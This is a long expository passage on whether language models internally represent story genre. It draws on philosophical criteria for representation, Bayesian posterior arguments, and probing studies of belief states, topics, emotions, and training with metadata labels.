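Whether the toy model represents genre depends partly on what counts as a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

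For the information criterion, she uses a probe. If $Z$ is the property, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about it before seeing the hidden state $h$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, then the mutual information satisfies

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - \mathcal{L}$$

With two equally common genres, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.7 bits about the genre. This is unsurprising for requested genre. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the final states recorded during writing almost certainly contain the full bit, because they differ for every prompt. A powerful enough probe could learn to recover the instruction and read off the genre. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the same worry about Othello-GPT, where a probe might recover the list of moves from the model's internal state and work out the board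 position itself. It takes the success of interventions on the model as the answer.

Harding's use criterion requires such an intervention. It must reduce the information about the property and leave everything else in the hidden state unchanged. The test is whether the model then performs worse. Both reducing the information and leaving the rest unchanged are difficult. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. With genre, it is also hard to say what "everything else" includes. If an experimenter removes science fiction from the lighthouse story's hidden states and the spaceships disappear, the cause could be the loss of information about genre or about space as a topic.

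A state must be able to misrepresent, because otherwise there is no way to say what it is about. Suppose the toy model reads a romance in which the keeper clears an airlock from the heating pipes, and the word "airlock" switches on $s$. The model may have mistaken the romance for science fiction, or $s$ may only ever have meant "a listed word has appeared", in which case it is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The problem is that if a state responds to both the right things and the wrong ones, we could say that it represents "one or the other" and is never mistaken. One common answer appeals to the state's function, including how later parts of the system use it. In the toy model, later parts use $s$ only to promote listed words, which favours interpreting $s$ as "a listed word has appeared".

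*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows that whether a real network has made an error depends on which simplified description of the network we prefer. If a network usually follows a simple rule, we can call the exceptions errors. We could also write a more complicated rule that covers all the exceptions, and then the network would make no errors. Choosing the simpler rule needs a justification, for instance that it predicts the network's behaviour better in new cases. A claim that a model represents science fiction, with occasional mistakes, needs the same justification.

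Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He doesn't require misrepresentation, and he rejects Harding's decision to tie representation to one task. Just as a map of Toronto should help someone get from any part of the city to any other, a representation of romance should help a model write a romance, continue one and recognise one. The original toy model doesn't meet this standard because it can act on a romance label but can't recognise a love story.

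His argument against the misrepresentation criterion is less convincing. He points out that a driver can use a correct map badly, and that a map with errors everywhere except on the highways is good for highway driving. This shows that the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and both maps could be wrong about the streets.

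### The case for a weaker standard

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) defend this usage as one of three legitimate ones in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. At their first level, a representation is any state that carries information about something. At the second, the information must also be useful for some goal or stored in a usable format, which in practice often means a linear probe can read it. At the third, the system must use the information. They don't rank the levels, and each suits different research questions.

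By the first standard, the inference from genre conditioning is valid. If the instructions produce different stories, some hidden states carry information about the requested genre, which is all the standard requires. Researchers can use it to compare layers or measure how mixed together different kinds of information are without first settling a philosophical dispute. But hidden states also carry information about a comma in the instruction, so by this standard the model represents the comma too. Baker and colleagues say that a person's heart rate represents their excitement by this standard, and acknowledge that it can't be used to identify misrepresentation or determine what a state is about.

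The second standard is more demanding and often sufficient in practice. Someone who wants to sort a library of stories by genre can train a classifier on a model's hidden states, even if the model never used those states to write romance. Finding genre in a simple form also shows how a model might control it, which is useful to know before attempting an intervention. The stronger term would still not apply under the account in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), because a state can share much information with a variable without the system responding to what the state is about.

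*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reaches roughly this point with a different property, whether a piece of language is coherent. A probe could decode coherence from the model's hidden states, even for families of examples it had not seen in training. Classifiers based on length or vocabulary stayed near chance, a check that would detect a model that relied on word lists. The paper still does not attribute a concept of impossibility to the model, which it says would require evidence that the pattern generalises to new systems of rules, holds across domains and models, and plays a causal part in the model's judgements.

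## Would a good predictor infer genre from the text?

A language model's training task gives a stronger reason than its output does to expect that it represents genre internally. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge mix of texts, most of which have no genre label. The best guess at the next word in a story depends on the story's genre, so a model that can infer the genre from the earlier words will predict better than one that can't. This argument also applies to re-reading, which the argument from outputs did not cover.

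### Updating on the words so far

Suppose the training texts come from two sources, science fiction and romance. The best possible prediction is an average of what each source would predict, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_g p(x_{t+1} \mid g, x_{1:t})\, p(g \mid x_{1:t})$$

The weights $p(g \mid x_{1:t})$ are called the posterior, and they come from Bayes' rule:

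$$p(g \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(g)\, p(x_{1:t} \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\, p(x_{1:t} \mid g')}$$

Dividing the posterior for science fiction ($S$) by the one for romance ($R$) cancels the denominator. If the evidence consists of cues $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that are independent within each genre, this leaves

$$\frac{p(S \mid c_{1:n})}{p(R \mid c_{1:n})} = \frac{p(S)}{p(R)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i \mid S)}{p(c_i \mid R)}$$

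Suppose the two genres are equally common, and the lighthouse story mentions an orbit, a cargo drone and a second moon, each three times as likely in science fiction as in romance. Each cue triples the odds of science fiction, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and then 27:1, which raises its probability from 1/2 to about 0.96. A kiss that is three times as likely in romance would bring the odds back down to 9:1. Real cues often overlap. If every story with a cargo drone also had a second moon, the moon would add no evidence and the odds would stop at 9:1.

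The update improves prediction. Suppose that after "The keeper opened the", the next word is "airlock" with probability 0.28 in science fiction and never in romance. A predictor that ignored the three cues would give "airlock" a probability of 0.14, while one that used them would give it 0.27.

Keeping a posterior over sources helps a predictor only to the extent that the sources imply different continuations. If two publishers put out exactly the same kind of romance, a predictor gains nothing by working out which one a story came from.

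An instruction provides evidence about genre before the story begins. If a request for science fiction leads to science fiction 99% of the time, the three cues raise the probability only from 0.99 to 0.9996. Three romance cues would instead lower it to 0.79, so science fiction would still be the better prediction. A model that has been told the genre has less to infer from the text, though it may still need to infer whether the story is a comedy. Evidence that models infer genre when they read unlabelled stories therefore doesn't establish that they do the same when they are told which genre to write.

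### From good predictions to hidden states

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, connect this to a model's internal states using predictive sufficient statistics. A predictive sufficient statistic is a summary of the text that predicts the next token as well as the whole text does. A perfect predictor's final state must be such a summary, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. When one of several fixed sources generates every token independently, the posterior over the sources, meaning the probability of each source given the text, is such a summary.

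For stories, this argument, like the one from outputs, applies to only one opening at a time. In the earlier example, the model's probability for "airlock" is 0.28 times the posterior for science fiction, so any state that gives the right prediction also determines the posterior. After a different sentence the factor will differ, so one probe might not be able to read genre from every state.

A transformer also doesn't have to carry a running estimate. A recurrent network, an older design, compresses everything it has read into one state, so that state must hold whatever the network will need later. A transformer can use attention to look back at "orbit" whenever the word becomes relevant. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that the theoretical result for recurrent networks has much less obvious implications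 for transformers. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether transformers keep such an estimate.

### Inferring the source from examples

Some evidence comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model uses the examples to infer a hidden "concept" behind the whole document, in this case the usual pattern of a short biography. Its formula for the prediction is the weighted average above, with concepts in place of genres. The paper proves that the right concept comes to dominate this average as examples accumulate, provided each example supplies enough evidence to outweigh the mismatch between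 the prompt and the training documents, which rarely string together unrelated sentences in this way.

They tested the idea on artificial text generated from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits visible tokens. The training set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples in the prompt, a 4-layer transformer got 60% of answers right, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples didn't help. The models also failed on concepts that were absent from training, as one would expect if they were choosing among known sources.

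The 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same prediction loss on new text, so average loss is an imperfect guide to how well a model infers the source. The experiment measured only answers, not hidden states. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models and tries to explain steering with it too.

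### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues looked inside the network. They trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and asked whether the hidden states contained the belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after token $x$ is

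$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the hidden state can never change, as with a story that stays in one genre, the update is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time.

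One of their illustrations shows why a belief can contain more than the next prediction. A process repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that a random digit comes next. After only "10", two positions in the cycle are equally likely, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. The next digit is 0 half the time in both cases, but the digit after that is always 0 in the first case and 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A model that discarded the difference would make worse predictions one step later. A model might likewise benefit from keeping track of genre through a stretch of story where it doesn't affect the next word.

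The first test used a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final hidden state recovered this fractal. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression's flexibility.

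A second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely followed distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). They followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2$ = 0.31). No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, and the regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together. A genre probe that reads one layer could therefore miss a posterior over genres that is spread across layers.

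These networks handled processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the experiment didn't test whether they used the beliefs to predict. A network can also predict well without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that does this and solves the second task perfectly. The linear beliefs that appear after ordinary training are therefore an empirical finding about how these networks learn. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention makes transformers depart from the ideal update in predictable ways, because it processes earlier tokens in parallel rather than one after another.

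### Larger models and more natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six existing models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. Late in the sequences, linear probes predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored very low.

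Part of that high score may come from the last few letters. Even when each letter was independent of the others, or depended only on the one before, probes recovered a surprising amount of what an observer would believe from a short run of recent letters. Sequences from the full process still gave higher scores in most cases. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief component of the hidden states at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. Substituting a random belief had no such effect. But the new belief also implies different next-token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

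These models had to learn each process from the prompt, and their predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. Genre should be easier for a language model in this respect, because its training data includes many stories of each genre. But a story, unlike a string of Fs and Qs, also has grammar, characters and plot, which might compete with genre for space in the hidden states.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used more realistic text. He had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program moved to a neighbouring one after about 20 tokens on average. He then trained a smaller model on the documents alone and probed it for the posterior over the eight directions. Because he controlled the steering, he could calculate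 the ideal posterior exactly, which nobody can do for genre.

The ideal observer identified the active direction 76% of the time. The best probe on the smaller model was right 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and its $R^2$ against the ideal posterior was 0.49. Another model, trained on text where the variable could jump to any direction, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from detecting the current direction's effect on the text, and only a little from using the order of the ring. Genre usually stays fixed throughout a story, so inferring it would mostly involve detecting such effects and adding them up.

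Jerpelea estimates that each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms). The lighthouse cue, which is three times as likely in one genre as in the other, carries $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats, as much as 11 to 22 of his tokens. The smaller model therefore learned to detect a variable with a fairly weak effect. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to detect such a variable from prose, but not that real training text contains one corresponding to "science fiction".

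### Recovering topics

Topic is more like genre than a planted variable is. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models encode the mixture of topics in a document. It defined topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and ignores word order. One topic that LDA found in Wikipedia articles gives high probability to "storm", "hurricane" and "winds".

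They first generated 10,000 artificial documents from five topics and trained a small transformer on them. A linear probe on the transformer's hidden states identified a document's main topic 82.8% of the time in the easiest setting and 70.5% in the hardest. A simpler classifier, which learned a vector for each word and used no language model, got 85.8% and 79.4%, so the hidden states gave no improvement over this text-only baseline.

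The Bayesian sum shows how the worry about Othello-GPT, that a probe might do the inference itself, applies here too. After three cues the log odds are $3\ln 3$. Suppose a hidden state has three entries that are each 1 if a particular cue has appeared. A linear probe with a weight of $\ln 3$ on each entry and no constant gives

$$\sigma(3 \ln 3) = \frac{27}{28}$$

A probe might recover the ideal posterior even if the model has only recorded which words occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training five transformers on text from five different sets of topics and probing each transformer for all five sets. The probes did well only when the topics matched those in the transformer's training text. If the transformers had only recorded the words, the probes should have worked for any set, so the transformers had evidently organised the words around the topics they had learned.

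The researchers then turned to existing models and real documents, with LDA's own estimates as the labels:

| Documents (20 topics) | Best language model | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | 88.5% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 5%, so even an untrained network preserves much of the information in the words. Training adds about 30 to 36 percentage points. But LDA calculated the labels from word counts, so a classifier given those counts could in principle reproduce most of the labels. The results show that trained models keep topic information in an accessible form, but not that they infer anything that isn't readily available from the words alone. Probe accuracy was also higher at positions where the model predicted the text better, as the theory predicts.

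Topic is easier to infer from a text than romance is. The topic of an article about hurricanes is still obvious after its words are shuffled, whereas shuffling a love story would remove the plot and leave only words such as "kiss" and "wedding".

### Emotion and genre during reading

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied whole stories. The paper tested emotions, genres and a set of arbitrary concepts, though a summary by the AI company Goodfire, *Meandering on Manifolds*, covers only the emotions. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short synthetic stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for one of six emotions, such as happiness or fear. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, a boy falls down a hole and later rescues some trapped creatures. The happiness rating dropped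 when he fell, and the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures. At the end, happiness rose and sadness fell.

In separate runs, the model read the same text without any question. Linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence predicted the ratings from the first runs with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error for genre ratings was also 0.09. The hidden state therefore contains information about emotion and genre even when the model isn't asked about them.

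Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that models track genre as they read, but it has several weaknesses. The labels were the model's own ratings, so the probes don't show that those ratings match human judgements of genre. The paper reports no error for a classifier based on the words alone. The probes' error for the arbitrary concepts, which included animals and magic, was 0.11, almost as low as for genre. Perhaps the hidden states contain enough information about a story to predict the answer to nearly any simple question about it, in which case genre would not be special.

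The paper's map of the genre ratings runs from positive to negative, with adventure in between, much like its map of emotions. The genre probes may have partly detected mood. A probe that distinguishes a tragic story from a lighthearted one might not distinguish a sad romance from a sad space adventure.

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model while it read. Adding a direction for one emotion also changed the model's ratings for related emotions. For example, steering towards sadness raised its ratings for anger too. When the researchers used directions taken from the probes, later layers undid a change made at one layer, so they had to steer seven layers at once. These results show that the directions can affect how the model judges a story. The model wasn't asked to write a story, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of an instruction to write romance.

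### Which distinctions would help prediction?

The Bayesian argument describes an ideal predictor, and real models fall short of it. For an ideal predictor, the three lighthouse cues give odds of 27:1 in any order. But in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some effect of order could be legitimate, because examples in a prompt aren't fully independent. In the study by Balcells and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. A story model could likewise get most of the benefit of knowing the genre from a few recent words, and training gives it little reason to keep a more careful estimate.

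Even a model with a good posterior might not store it as one variable. The evidence for science fiction could be spread over separate estimates of the setting, the technology, the tone and the likely ending. Jerpelea describes a 2026 experiment in which transformers trained on several independent hidden variables represented each in a nearly separate region of the hidden state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds the same kind of separation for two interacting agents. A probe trained on genre labels could add up the separate estimates into a single score that the model never computes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that when a language model had to infer the mean and spread of a distribution, its beliefs lay on curved surfaces that took multiple linear probes to read. A single direction for "science fiction" may therefore capture only part of a posterior.

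Finally, the sources that help prediction may not be the genres that bookshops use. Zhang and colleagues say their own topics are unlikely to match the ones a language model arrives at. If the model's distinctions were finer than genre, we could still recover genre from them. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.5 to space opera, 0.3 to stories about robots and 0.2 to historical romance, adding the first two would give 0.8 for science fiction. Recovering genre would be harder if the distinctions cut across it. A model might instead separate amateur fiction from published novels, or old books from new ones, because these differ in spelling, sentence length and punctuation on every page. If half the stories in each group were science fiction and half were romance, knowing a story's group for certain would still leave the odds on its genre at 1:1.

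## Does training with labels make a model represent them?

The distinctions that a model learns from unlabelled text may not match the genres that readers use, but a developer can supply those genres directly by putting a genre label in front of every training text. Training a model this way does not necessarily make it better at recognising the genres, because following a label is a different task from recognising a genre, and practice at one can make the model worse at the other.

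### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, and put a label called a control code in front of every training sequence. The code named the text's source, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" for Amazon reviews, or "Horror" for the Reddit forum r/nosleep. The model learned to predict each token from the code and the earlier tokens.

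After training, the model continued the same opening differently under different codes. Given "A knife", it wrote about a scream and a weeping spider under "Horror", and about a satisfied customer's 4.0 rating under "Reviews".

These codes mark a text's source rather than its genre. "Horror" and "Scary" come closest to story genres, since each covers a forum for frightening stories. But "Books" covers all the text taken from Project Gutenberg, so a science fiction novel and a romance would carry the same code.

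Keskar and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to estimate where a text came from. They computed the text's probability under each code and applied Bayes' rule, with codes in place of genres. They treated every code as equally common because weighting codes by their actual shares of the training data favoured the largest sources too heavily. Project Gutenberg ranked as the most likely source for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet. The rankings could be fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. One token can shift the odds between two codes, as a single cue tripled the odds of science fiction in the lighthouse story.

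Success at this kind of scoring is weak evidence about hidden states, because every run includes a code and the posterior comes from comparing the runs afterwards, outside the model. The toy model with two word lists would do well at it. In that model, "airlock" is about 20 times as likely under the science fiction label as under the romance label, so a story that contains the word would get a 95% probability of science fiction. But when the original version of the toy model reads "airlock" without a label, both of its genre entries stay at 0.

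CTRL's training also did little to reward inferring a text's source from the text itself, because the input always included a control code identifying the source.

### Labels on artificial grammars

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether training a model with labels helps it infer those labels later, when they are not given. It uses artificial sentences, for which the correct labels are known exactly. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each level has two sets of rules, one of which is chosen at random for each sentence. Five binary labels record these choices, which together determine which of 32 possible grammars generates the sentence.

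The researchers trained versions of a 12-layer transformer with zero, one, three or five labels. In the versions with labels, half of the training sentences began with them and half with uninformative placeholders. In the version without labels, every sentence began with placeholders. The training loss covered the sentence but not the labels, so no model was trained directly to predict a label.

Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models sentences with placeholders and probed for the hidden labels. They averaged the hidden states over five consecutive tokens and trained one linear probe per label, using 7,000 sentences for training and 1,500 others for the final test. A prediction counted as correct only if the probes correctly identified every label from the first level down to a given level. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% for the first label alone and about 3% for all five.

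After five tokens, the model trained without labels did considerably better than the models trained with three or five labels, which were near chance even though half of their training sentences came with the right answers. The gap largely closed at 50 to 100 tokens. These results come from the last layer, and probes of three earlier layers showed a similar pattern.

This did not show in the models' average predictions. On unlabelled sentences, the next-token loss at position 5 was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with five labels. At position 50, the losses were 0.7483 and 0.7479. When the labels were present, the models trained with them predicted much better. The similar losses on unlabelled sentences complicate the Bayesian argument that a good predictor should infer genre from the text, because networks that predict equally well on average can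 differ greatly in what a linear probe recovers from them.

The difference did show up when the models had to write. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the start of a sentence and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically:

| Labels in training | 1 token given | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
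| One | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given the first five tokens of a sentence, the model trained with five labels never produced a grammatical sentence, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. With 25 tokens or more, the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better. The measure accepts either set of rules at every level, so it doesn't test whether a model continued a sentence under the same labels that produced its opening.

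Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern using the weighted average from the Bayesian account, with combinations of labels in place of genres. It splits the model's task into inferring the rules from the opening and continuing the sentence once the rules are known. Training with labels gives the model practice at continuing sentences but not at inferring the rules, because the labels reveal them. Poor inference therefore hurts the model's results when the opening is short, but when the opening is long, the rules are easy to infer and the extra practice at using them helps.

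This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The model trained without labels was trained on twice as many unlabelled sentences as the others, so part of its advantage might come from more training under the test conditions. Higuchi and colleagues also suggest that the losses are nearly identical because worse inference and better use of the labels cancel out in the average. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if they cancelled almost exactly at every position measured, including after five tokens, where the probes find almost no trace of the labels.

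Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that conditioning on a label can reduce what probes recover from the text alone. A model trained on stories with genre labels might write science fiction and romance that any reader could tell apart, yet a probe might recover little about genre from its hidden states when it reads "The keeper climbed the stairs" without a label. It is unclear how often this happens with real genres. A story can give strong clues to its genre within a sentence, and 50 to 100 tokens is only about a paragraph, so any deficit might disappear early in the story.

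### Labels on real text

Developers still train models with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training texts each began with a line giving the content type, language, domain and source. At first, the training loss included this line. But because the line comes before the text, predicting it can teach the model how common each kind of text is, but not how to recognise one. The developers excluded the line from the loss in a later stage.

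Researchers usually add labels to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tried short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", and found that they worked about as well as labels based on a text's source. The paper offers the preliminary hypothesis that labels help a model learn more structured representations. Higuchi's probe results are evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis, at least for short texts.

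Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) looked for a similar effect of prompt length on real web pages in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with labels on 90% of the documents, and then tested them without labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained with web addresses as labels averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, against 46.7% for an ordinary model. Without examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. So the benefit appeared mainly with longer prompts, as expected from Higuchi's account. However, benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model infers a source, and worked examples also help a model in other ways.

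Training with topic and format labels, which are closer to genre than web addresses are, did not improve results on unlabelled prompts. The model trained with them averaged 46.7% with five examples, the same as the ordinary model. Adding a suitable label at test time raised its average to 47.5%, so it had evidently learned to use the labels.

These labels were also effective for steering what the model wrote. To strengthen their effect, the researchers ran the model with and without a label and combined the two sets of word scores:

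$$s = s_{\varnothing} + \gamma\,(s_g - s_{\varnothing})$$

Here $s_{\varnothing}$ is a word's score without the label, $s_g$ is its score with the label, and a $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates the difference. In the toy model, the science fiction label raises the score of "airlock" from 0 to 3, and $\gamma = 1.5$ would raise it to 4.5. This adjustment happens after the network has computed its scores, so it can make two sets of stories easier to tell apart by genre without changing the network. A larger difference in output therefore does not necessarily come from a clearer representation.

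Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) provide the main opposing evidence in *Beyond URLs*. They trained similar models with labels for quality or for topic and format, then probed them for topic with only an empty label in front of the text. The probing task covered 20 topics, with 1,000 web pages for each. Probe accuracy was higher for models trained with either type of label than for a model trained without any, and detailed labels helped slightly more than coarse ones. The gain from quality labels is more interesting because those labels don't name the topic.

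This result is compatible with Higuchi's. The probes read the hidden state at the hundredth token (or the last one, in a shorter document), and the gap in the artificial grammars had mostly closed by then. The probes were also small three-layer neural networks, which can find patterns that a linear probe would miss. Finding out whether training with labels hurts early recognition of topic would require probing the same models after the first few words.

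The position of a label affects what the model learns from it. When the label comes first, the model learns to write the text that follows. Fan and colleagues also tried putting labels after the text and kept them in the training loss, which trains the model to infer the label from the text. With detailed topic and format labels at the end, the average benchmark score rose from 46.7% to 47.3%. A label at the end of each story would be the more natural choice for a developer who wanted a model to recognise romance.

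### Stories written to order

A label can also shape the training data without appearing in it. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about two million short English stories in simple language. Each prompt specified a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (such as secret societies), a style (such as lyric writing) and a narrative feature (such as inner monologue). The researchers then trained small models (1.25 million to 35 million parameters) on the stories. In the lighthouse example, this would be like giving one model the instruction and training another on the story it wrote.

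None of the labels is exactly "genre". "Space exploration" and "robots and technology" are topics, "romance" is a theme, and "romantic" is a style. The same story can therefore be labeled as both science fiction and romance. For example, a love story set on an orbital lighthouse could carry all the relevant labels.

Finke and colleagues first tested whether the labels could be recovered from the stories. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 stories and the full list of options for each label, and asked it to reason before choosing. The chance level follows from the number of options:

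| Label | Options | Random guessing | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 2.1% | 49.0% |
| Theme | 63 | 1.6% | 22.5% |
| Style | 23 | 4.3% | 14.5% |
| Narrative feature | 26 | 3.8% | 15.5% |

The judge's accuracy was far above chance on topic and theme, and three to four times chance on style and narrative feature. With only 200 stories, the margin of error for topic is about seven percentage points. Many of the mistakes may be harmless, because some topics are nearly the same. No reader could reliably tell whether a prompt said "outer space" or "space exploration", or "hidden treasures" or "treasure hunts". Finke and colleagues treat the accuracies as lower bounds on the quality of the labels.

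They then probed the small models for the same labels. Each probe combined the hidden states across the whole story, using weights learned in training, and passed the result to a linear classifier. A plain average worked less well, probably because it gave too much influence to uninformative words. The probes were clearly more accurate than the judge in every model except the smallest. Accuracy was highest at layer 6 of the 30-million-parameter model, and in the two largest models it was about 30% lower near the first layers. Finke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to detect the features internally.

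The comparison with the judge can't support that conclusion, because the judge had no training on the labels. The probes trained on about 260,000 labelled stories, enough to learn patterns in GPT-4o-mini's writing, including any small differences between its "outer space" and "space exploration" stories. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same stories and labels but using only the words, which might also beat the judge. In the earlier experiment on artificial documents with five topics, such a text-only baseline did better than the probe.

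To save money and encourage variety, Finke and colleagues often asked GPT-4o-mini for several stories at once, all with the same labels. Stories from the same batch may share an idea or a structure. If a batch is split between the training and test sets, a probe can also gain accuracy by recognising these similarities instead of the style.

Two checks with damaged networks are more informative than the judge. In the first, the researchers replaced all the weights of the 35-million-parameter model with random ones, and the probes still reached about 40% of their accuracy on the trained model. Like the topic score of the untrained GPT-2, this accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned. In the second, they ablated only the attention, and the probes kept 50 to 80% of their accuracy. Without working attention, a hidden state reflects little more than the word at its own position, so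 a probe that combines such states resembles a classifier based on word counts. Much of the probes' accuracy could therefore come from individual words.

The rest seems to depend on what the model learned about words in context. But neither check is quite a text-only baseline, because the remaining layers were trained with attention, and removing it may scramble information that a classifier trained on the words themselves could use.

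Finke and colleagues also added noise to the hidden states while training the probes. Moderate noise lowered accuracy by only a few per cent, so the probes were not relying on tiny numerical differences. But a strong signal from a handful of words would withstand noise equally well, so this check doesn't show whether the probes detected a pattern across the story or just a few telltale nouns.

The SimpleStories result is almost the reverse of the grammar experiment's. Higuchi's models were trained with labels but were then bad at inferring them from short texts. The SimpleStories models learned from the stories, and their hidden states came to contain the labels in a form that a probe could use. Whether a model was trained with labels does not by itself explain either result.

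### Labels that the model writes itself

Instruction tuning tends to make a model's stories more alike. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used labels to address this problem. They had another model write short tags for each passage of the training text, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure", and placed the tags before the passage. During instruction tuning they kept the tags but left them out of the loss, so that the model would improve its responses without narrowing its choice of tags. When someone asks the finished model for a story, it first writes its own tags and then a story that matches them.

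The researchers had another language model write eight one-word descriptions of each story, including its genre, location and main character's name, and measured variety as the average entropy of these descriptions. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary instruction tuning reduced the score from 8.56 to 6.88, while the version trained with tags scored 8.30. But that version scored only 7.01 when it wrote stories without writing tags first. In the two smaller sizes, skipping the tags made the stories slightly less varied than those from the model with ordinary tuning.

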